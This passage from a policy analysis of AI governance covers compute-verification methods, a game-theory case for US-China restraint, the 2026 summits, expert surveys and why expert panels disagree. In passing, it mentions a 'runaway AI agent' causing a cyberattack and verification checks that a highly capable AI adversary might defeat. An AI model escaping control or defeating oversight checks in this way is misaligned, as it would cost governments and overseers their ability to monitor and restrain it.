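The checks are more useful when inspectors compare their results. For example, a data centre's operator might report one training run of 10^23 operations, while chip records show 1,000 chips at the site and an inspection finds that they ran at full capacity for 60 days. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, the chips could have performed about 2 × 10^24 operations, which is 20 times the reported total and twice the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The operator could have used the chips mostly to answer customers' questions, so inspectors need to distinguish training a model from running one.

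**Chip records** are the closest to being usable for new chips, because only a few companies can make them. Finding existing chips is harder and would require intelligence agencies, police and company records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of looking for undeclared data centres, on the grounds that such centres are difficult to detect.

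Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, and hope that tamper-resistant features on the chips will later reduce the number of visits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others need major investment. It concludes that states could probably verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

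**Reports on computing use** need no new technology, but the developers who write them have a stake in the contents. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Hardware that could confirm a report automatically is at an early stage of development.

**Interviews and whistleblower programmes** could also start without new technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, few enough for inspectors to interview a meaningful share. Both methods depend on those people being able to speak freely, so a government that punishes leaks would have to grant its researchers unusual protection.

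Progress since 2025 looks slow. In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that the US government help build prototypes, test sites and a first fully verifiable data centre. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Chinese and Western researchers, sort the methods into oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and checks built into infrastructure. In November they judged that these methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. An agreement signed now would have to rely mainly on records, visits, intelligence and interviews.

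An article in War on the Rocks argues that each step toward stricter verification may expose strategically valuable information, while hiding that information leaves doubts that domestic opponents of a deal can exploit. Inspectors who can see enough to identify a training run might also learn how a company trains its models.

Cryptography may reduce this conflict. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without showing the data. China could prove, for instance, that no run in a set of logs exceeded 10^24 operations, without revealing what the runs were for. The proof would not cover computers missing from the logs, so the United States would still need chip records and inspections. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly recommends checking a narrow set of claims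 while keeping model parameters and training data secret. It also recommends supplementing the technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

Verification could become harder as AI grows more capable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand a highly capable AI adversary, which is a reason to build them early.

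### Martin and Kelly's audited constraints

Verification is useful only if states would prefer an agreement to a race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Whether they are right depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing while the other holds back. The table gives invented values for one country; higher is better.

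| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

With these values, each country prefers mutual restraint, but holding back alone is the worst outcome. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better only when p is above two-thirds. Verification can make restraint the better choice by giving each government that much confidence in the other.

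The argument fails if a government believes that racing alone would win it a lasting advantage. If that outcome is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival doesn't help. The agreement then has to make cheating worse than holding back. If the rival would start racing as soon as it detected cheating, and q is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 5(1 − q) + 2q. Holding back is better once q exceeds one-third, so here too verification would not have to be perfect.

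The second part of their argument, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, covers what the two countries would agree to. Martin and Kelly hold that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Constraining the process lets auditors check along the way whether a developer stayed within a computing limit or got approval before a deployment, whereas a bare promise not to build superintelligence leaves them nothing to check until someone breaks it. But as with the Illinois audits, a developer could pass by following a lax process.

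### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed experts between April 30 and June 16, 2026, and received 362 responses. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports the results. Respondents scored how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035, on a scale from each major country having its own competing framework to all of them following common rules with enforcement.

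On a scale where 100 means fully coherent, respondents gave an average score of 32 and a median of 29, and more than 80 percent chose a score in the fragmented half. Like the European experts who doubted that global governance was likely by 2030, they expected little from international cooperation.

A plurality thought a deal between the US and China was the most likely route to a binding multilateral agreement, though they didn't necessarily expect one. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call such a deal "a dim prospect".

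More than 70 percent of respondents said that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The answer about a treaty is hardly informative, because a binding treaty is itself a set of common rules. The answer about an accident is more useful to policymakers; only 9 percent expected an accident to have minimal effect. Brandt and Segal conclude from this in their summary that respondents consider an accident the most likely trigger for change. But the published results show only what respondents think would follow an accident, not how likely they think one is.

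CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and the sample was far from globally representative. Of those who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America, and 41 percent of those who gave an age were 65 or older. Seventy-three percent considered themselves familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent with AI's technical development. Only 237 people answered every section.

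Forecasts of how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035 differed by age. Among respondents aged 65 or older, 32 percent expected only a few, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. The number of actors matters for a treaty because a deal between two governments could cover most of the frontier if only a few can build such models. If dozens of states and companies can, the two governments would also have to bring in or restrain everyone else.

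### The US–China talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

The United States and China agreed to more at the September summit in Washington, where they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could let one government tell the other that a cyberattack came from a runaway AI agent and was not deliberate. It does not limit what either side may build or give anyone a right to inspect.

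The November summit in Shenzhen produced broader but less substantive language. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the US had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just beforehand. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which relies on his spoken account. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

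In an earlier and similarly loose understanding, Xi and President Biden both affirmed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's.

The talks have followed the route that CFR's respondents considered most likely, but have not yet produced a common rule with enforcement, the survey's definition of coherent governance. The survey's forecast is for 2035, so a few months of diplomacy can't confirm or refute it.

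China's view of arms control is one reason for doubt. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing would regard any limit on its AI as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists describe as a struggle in which great powers try to protect their advantages. It adds that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China has never had a comparable scare. This is consistent with the survey respondents' belief that an accident would bring countries together.

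In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the US to threaten to throttle trade unless China accepts mutual limits. The threat might get China to negotiate, but it could also confirm the suspicion that limits are a way to hold China back. IFP suggests a less confrontational start, in which the two governments use their AI dialogue to write guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them, which they could do before agreeing on any limit.

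## Why expert panels reach different verdicts

Nine expert panels have judged the instruments described so far, and each answered a different question. The table lists the panels roughly by date. It omits California's disclosure law because the evidence on that law is an early record rather than a panel's verdict.

| Instrument | Panel | Date | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 safety practices, including audits | 51 experts, many from AGI labs | 2023 | Should the labs do this? | 98% support third-party audits of models |
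| UN agency and national licences | 229 people in the Millennium Project's Delphi | Nov–Dec 2023 | How highly do you score this requirement? | 39% give national licensing a top score |
| The EU AI Act and related policies | 29 European experts | Apr–June 2024 | How likely, desirable or important is this? | Enforcement resources matter most; 80% reject continued reliance on self-regulation |
| Thresholds | 166 experts | Autumn 2024 | Who should set thresholds, and what should they measure? | Outsiders should verify them; opinion divides most over compute |
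| 27 measures for general-purpose AI | 76 experts | Published Nov 2024 | Would this reduce a stated risk if the law required it and developers did it well? | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments lead |
| 11 categories of American law and policy | 24 US-based experts (RAND) | Jan–Feb 2025 | Would this push developers to make a catastrophe less likely, and is it desirable and feasible? | Voluntary standards and disclosure incentives lead; mandatory audits are near the bottom |
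| Unspecified "pragmatic mitigations" | 272 experts (MIT) | Sept–Nov 2025 | How likely is a catastrophe with and without them? | They remove around half of the worst risks |
| Common international rules | 362 respondents (CFR) | Apr–June 2026 | How coherent will AI governance be in 2035? | 32 on average, where 100 is fully coherent |
| Government restriction of a release | LEAP's experts and superforecasters | May–June 2026 | When will it happen? | 50% by 2030 |

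The panels seem to contradict each other on audits and voluntary standards. Experts rated audits among the best measures in the survey of 27, but among the worst in RAND's study, whose panel answered only a few months later. Voluntary standards were one of the RAND panel's two favourites, yet most of the European panel did not want the EU to keep relying on self-regulation through standards and codes of practice.

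### How one expert could give both answers

Suppose an American expert values an instrument by multiplying three estimates:

value = chance of adoption × chance of enforcement × share of the risk removed

The numbers below are invented. For a voluntary standard, "enforcement" means that companies keep to it.

| | Mandatory audits | Voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 0.15 | 0.7 |
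| Chance of enforcement, once adopted | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Share of the risk removed, if enforced | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value | 0.036 | 0.035 |

This expert could honestly rank the two instruments in opposite orders in the two studies. The survey of 27 measures assumes that each measure is law and that developers carry it out well. This sets the first two numbers to 1, so audits score higher than standards, at 0.4 to 0.1. The RAND panel also considered feasibility, on which standards score higher, at 0.7 to 0.15.

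The same numbers can also lead to the European panel's verdict. When that panel met, the EU was about to have a binding law, so the chance that it would adopt legal duties was close to 1. An audit duty would then be worth 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Voluntary standards would be worth only 0.05 even if every company signed up to them. The same expert could therefore recommend voluntary standards in the US and object to relying on them in the EU.

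With all three estimates included, the two instruments almost tie, so a small change in one estimate can reverse their order. Lowering the audits' chance of adoption from 0.15 to 0.14 puts them behind, while doubling it to 0.3 doubles their value to 0.072 and puts them far ahead. To rank the two correctly, the expert would have to know the chance of adoption to within about a percentage point, and nobody can predict what a legislature will do that precisely.

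The formula leaves out costs and side effects. It also treats the instruments as competing options, although standards give auditors something to check against. If having a standard raised the chance that audits are adopted from 0.15 to 0.2, the value of standards would rise by 0.05 × 0.24, or 0.012, about a third of their original score.

The real panels may still have disagreed with each other. Different people answered different questions, so readers cannot tell from the published results whether the verdicts differ because of wording or opinion. Researchers could find out by asking the same people all of the questions.

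### What economists disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study on a related subject, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago led the work. Participants estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast the American economy both on their overall beliefs and on the assumption that each scenario had come true.

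Asking experts both how likely rapid AI progress is and what they expect if it happens separates disagreements about the pace of AI from disagreements about its effects. Two economists might agree that growth will be 4 percent a year if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it isn't, but disagree widely about how likely rapid progress is. Or they might agree on the odds of rapid progress but expect different growth from it.

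Karger and colleagues split the total variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' forecasts of economic growth up to 2030 into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
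| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement made up only about a sixth of the spread, and 98 percent of that disagreement was about the effects of AI rather than its pace. The economists' differences over pace hardly changed their growth forecasts. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a chance of between 6.7 and 20 percent. Their median growth forecast was 2.6 percent a year in the moderate scenario and 3.3 percent in the rapid one, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7 to 20 percent adds only about 0.1 points to expected growth. Forecasts differed more within the rapid scenario, where the middle half ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

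This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ over how fast AI will advance. One weakness of the result is that each scenario combined software with robotics, so two people who assumed "rapid" progress may have had different capabilities in mind. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because participants who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

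The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it treats economists' disagreement over which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. This probably doesn't overturn the finding, because going from the lower to the upper quartile of belief in slow progress would reduce expected growth by about a quarter of a point, while the middle half of the overall forecasts spanned a full point.

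### From forecasts to policy preferences

The same participants estimated the effects of six economic policies, ignoring politics, then said whether they supported each policy and how likely the United States was to adopt it by the end of 2026. The order of the policies differed across the economists' three sets of answers.

The economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise the share of adults in the labour force by one percentage point by 2030, the largest effect of any policy they assessed. Only 13.7 percent of them supported it, and the group's median estimate of its chance of adoption was below 1 percent. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, yet 62.3 percent supported it, some because they saw it as a social stabiliser. Retraining had the most support, at 71.8 percent, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting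 the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that the economists gave it only a 10 percent chance of adoption.

The same panel would have ranked a different instrument first depending on which one of these questions a study asked.

Forecasts also explained little of the gap between economists and the public. Both groups expected growth of about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, but 57.1 percent of the public supported a job guarantee, about four times the share among economists. The two groups evidently wanted different things from government, or disagreed about what the guarantee would cost.

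No panel in the first table answered all of the questions needed to judge AI regulation fully, which are how likely a named legislature is to adopt each instrument by a given date, how likely the instrument is to be properly enforced, and how much risk it would remove under slow and rapid AI progress. The economists' survey took participants eight hours on average, so a comparable study of AI regulation would need participants willing to spend a long time on it or a list much shorter than 27 measures.

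### Disagreements that better questions would not remove

Experts would differ even if they answered identical questions, partly because they worry about different harms. RAND asked only about catastrophes. The European panel worried most about concentrated power, while 46 percent picked disinformation and 41 percent algorithmic discrimination among the main risks to democratic societies. A licensing law might make a biological attack less likely but also protect large developers from competitors, so one panel could support it and the other oppose it. Ojanen and colleagues found that the Europeans favoured antitrust enforcement and public infrastructure, which would do little to stop an attack.

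This difference can be hard to see when experts use the same word. The MIT study classed deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy as "catastrophic" once they passed set levels. Saeri and colleagues accept that these harms may not be equally bad, and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to quantify.

Beliefs about timing can also reverse an expert's ranking of instruments. Suppose an audit law would take four years to pass and implement, while companies could adopt a voluntary standard in one. If models become dangerous in three years, only the standard will be in place, but if they take ten, the audit law will have been in force for six years. Expecting danger soon can therefore lead an expert to prefer the standard, even though it is weaker, or an emergency power that needs no new law. One European expert noted that the AI Act took years to draft and many people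 still thought it rushed. Another comment in the study was that waiting could let the market settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change.

Licences, compute thresholds and treaties all work best if only a few organisations can build frontier models. Experts disagree about whether that will last, as the wide differences between age groups in CFR's survey showed. If half the risk came from developers beyond the reach of any rule, audits and voluntary standards in the example above would each lose half their value, so their ranking would stay the same. But measures that protect people regardless of who built the model, such as repairing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA, would look better than both.

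Trust in governments and companies also affects the estimates. An expert who thinks officials are incompetent will give a lower estimate of the chance of enforcement, while one who thinks they will abuse their powers sees a harm that the formula leaves out. Cibralic and colleagues expect business and civil society to fill some of the gaps left by governments, partly by shaping market incentives for safety. They based this on a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises. The European expert who said that competition makes self-regulation "wholly unsuitable" would doubt that market incentives promote safety.

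The MIT panel rated competition between developers or states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, with both averaging 3.49 out of 5. Other people worry more about losing this race than about the race itself. Both groups could support a treaty with good verification, because it would restrain everyone. They disagree about rules that bind only one country, such as an American licensing law. The first group expects such a law to slow the race, while the second expects it to let China win. Ojanen and colleagues add that AI companies often use talk of a race to resist oversight. That is a reason to check the claim carefully, though it may still be true.

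### Ratings of political feasibility over time

Political feasibility can change faster than the other two estimates. RAND's ratings were more than a year old when Romanosky and colleagues published them, and Illinois enacted its audit mandate four months later. The panel also could not have known that Democrats would win both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

By then, audits were already part of a proposed bargain in Congress. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page House draft from June that would require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. A Republican and a Democrat wrote the draft together, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too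 little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported.

Some legislators who would vote against audits on their own might accept them in exchange for overriding state laws, while some supporters of audits would reject that trade. According to Stan, the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws. Licensing may therefore depend on the same kind of bargain.

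A low rating might also help bring about the outcome it predicts. If legislators read that audits are among the least promising options, they may not draft a bill, and the absence of a law will then seem to confirm the rating. RAND's advice to focus on measures that need no federal involvement could have this effect. The published rating evidently did not prevent a law in Illinois, but nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to draft because of such ratings.

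The best argument for including feasibility is that legislators have limited time and need to know what can pass. Leaving it out would not make an unpopular bill any easier to pass. Reporting feasibility separately from effectiveness would help, because readers could still see which instruments are useful but unlikely to pass. Ojanen and colleagues did something similar by publishing desirability and probability side by side.

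Organisers could also ask experts how likely adoption is under stated conditions. Suppose an audit law has a 10 percent chance of passing without a serious AI accident and a 60 percent chance after one, and the chance of an accident is 10 percent. The overall chance of passing is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15, as in the earlier example. Without an accident, audits are worth 0.024 and voluntary standards are the better choice. After one, audits are worth 0.144, about four times as much as standards. A legislator who knew this might prepare an audit bill now and wait for an opportunity to introduce it.

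Many participants in the economic study expected rapid AI progress to make new policies more likely in the long term, and some thought it would make a universal basic income inevitable.

### Dated predictions against events

Several panels and analysts made predictions that events have begun to test.

| Prediction | Date | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New uses of export controls to oversee AI are "likely in the near future" (Institute for Law & AI) | During the Biden administration | Happened in June 2026, though the forecast had no deadline |
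| AI will develop too fast for governments over the next ten years (18 of 22 European experts thought this likely) | Mid-2024 | Delays in EU enforcement support it, but the statement has no agreed measure |
| Severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years (14% thought this likely) | Mid-2024 | No general restriction; the American directive covered two models for 18 days |
| Robust global governance by 2030 (27% thought this likely) | Mid-2024 | Open, with no binding agreement so far |
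| Comprehensive federal measures are unlikely within five to ten years (RAND) | Early 2025 | Correct so far; the period ends between 2030 and 2035 |
| Progress may depend on states and voluntary action (RAND) | Early 2025 | Correct so far: three state laws and a voluntary agreement |
| A government restricts a model's initial release: 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Open, with no clear case |

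Events so far support the pessimists. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that attempts at comprehensive rules in Congress had repeatedly failed because of various political obstacles. The draft it described tried to avoid opposition by focusing on frontier developers and leaving out most companies that use their models. If such a law passed, people could dispute whether it was "comprehensive", because the published summary of the RAND study doesn't define the term.

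Predicting that a bill will not pass is usually correct. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150, or about 12 percent, became law. If forecasts are scored by their average squared error, where lower is better, giving every one of those bills a 12 percent chance would score about 0.11, compared with 0.25 for giving each a 50 percent chance. Experts would have to score below 0.11 to show that they could tell which bills would pass. This standard is rough because the bills range from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and audit mandates may pass at a different rate.

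Most of the panels' predictions cannot be given such a score. On the European scale, "unlikely" could mean a 10 percent chance to one expert and 40 percent to another. In that study, 19 percent thought it likely that EU regulation would drive leading companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere, and 46 percent thought it unlikely, but the statement they judged included no date or minimum number of departures. The economists' probabilities for the six policies are much easier to check because their deadline is the end of December 2026.

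### Evidence on experts' accuracy

Most research on expert forecasting is not about AI policy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cites earlier findings that specialists forecast poorly in their own subjects, and warns that its participants have no known forecasting skill. It still considers them among the people best placed to make informed guesses about AI, and recommends combining their answers with hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters. AI researchers may also understand how a model works without knowing how a law will affect the company that built it.

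The survey found that people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher estimates of them. They may have learned something others missed, or people who already expected disaster may have been more likely to study the subject.

A better test would compare a policy's predicted effect with the effect researchers later measure. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) did this with language models instead of experts. The models read the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, then forecast the size of the results. Across 3,068 results from 39 papers, their forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect or predicting the average effect found in other papers.

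Researchers could test human panels on AI policy in the same way, by asking them to predict the effects of parts of an instrument that are small enough for an experiment. A panel could predict, for example, how many more flaws outsiders would report if a developer doubled its bug bounty, or whether auditors assigned at random would find more problems than auditors the developer chose. Accurate predictions would make the panel's other estimates more credible, but would not show that it could judge how much an audit law reduces the risk of a catastrophe.
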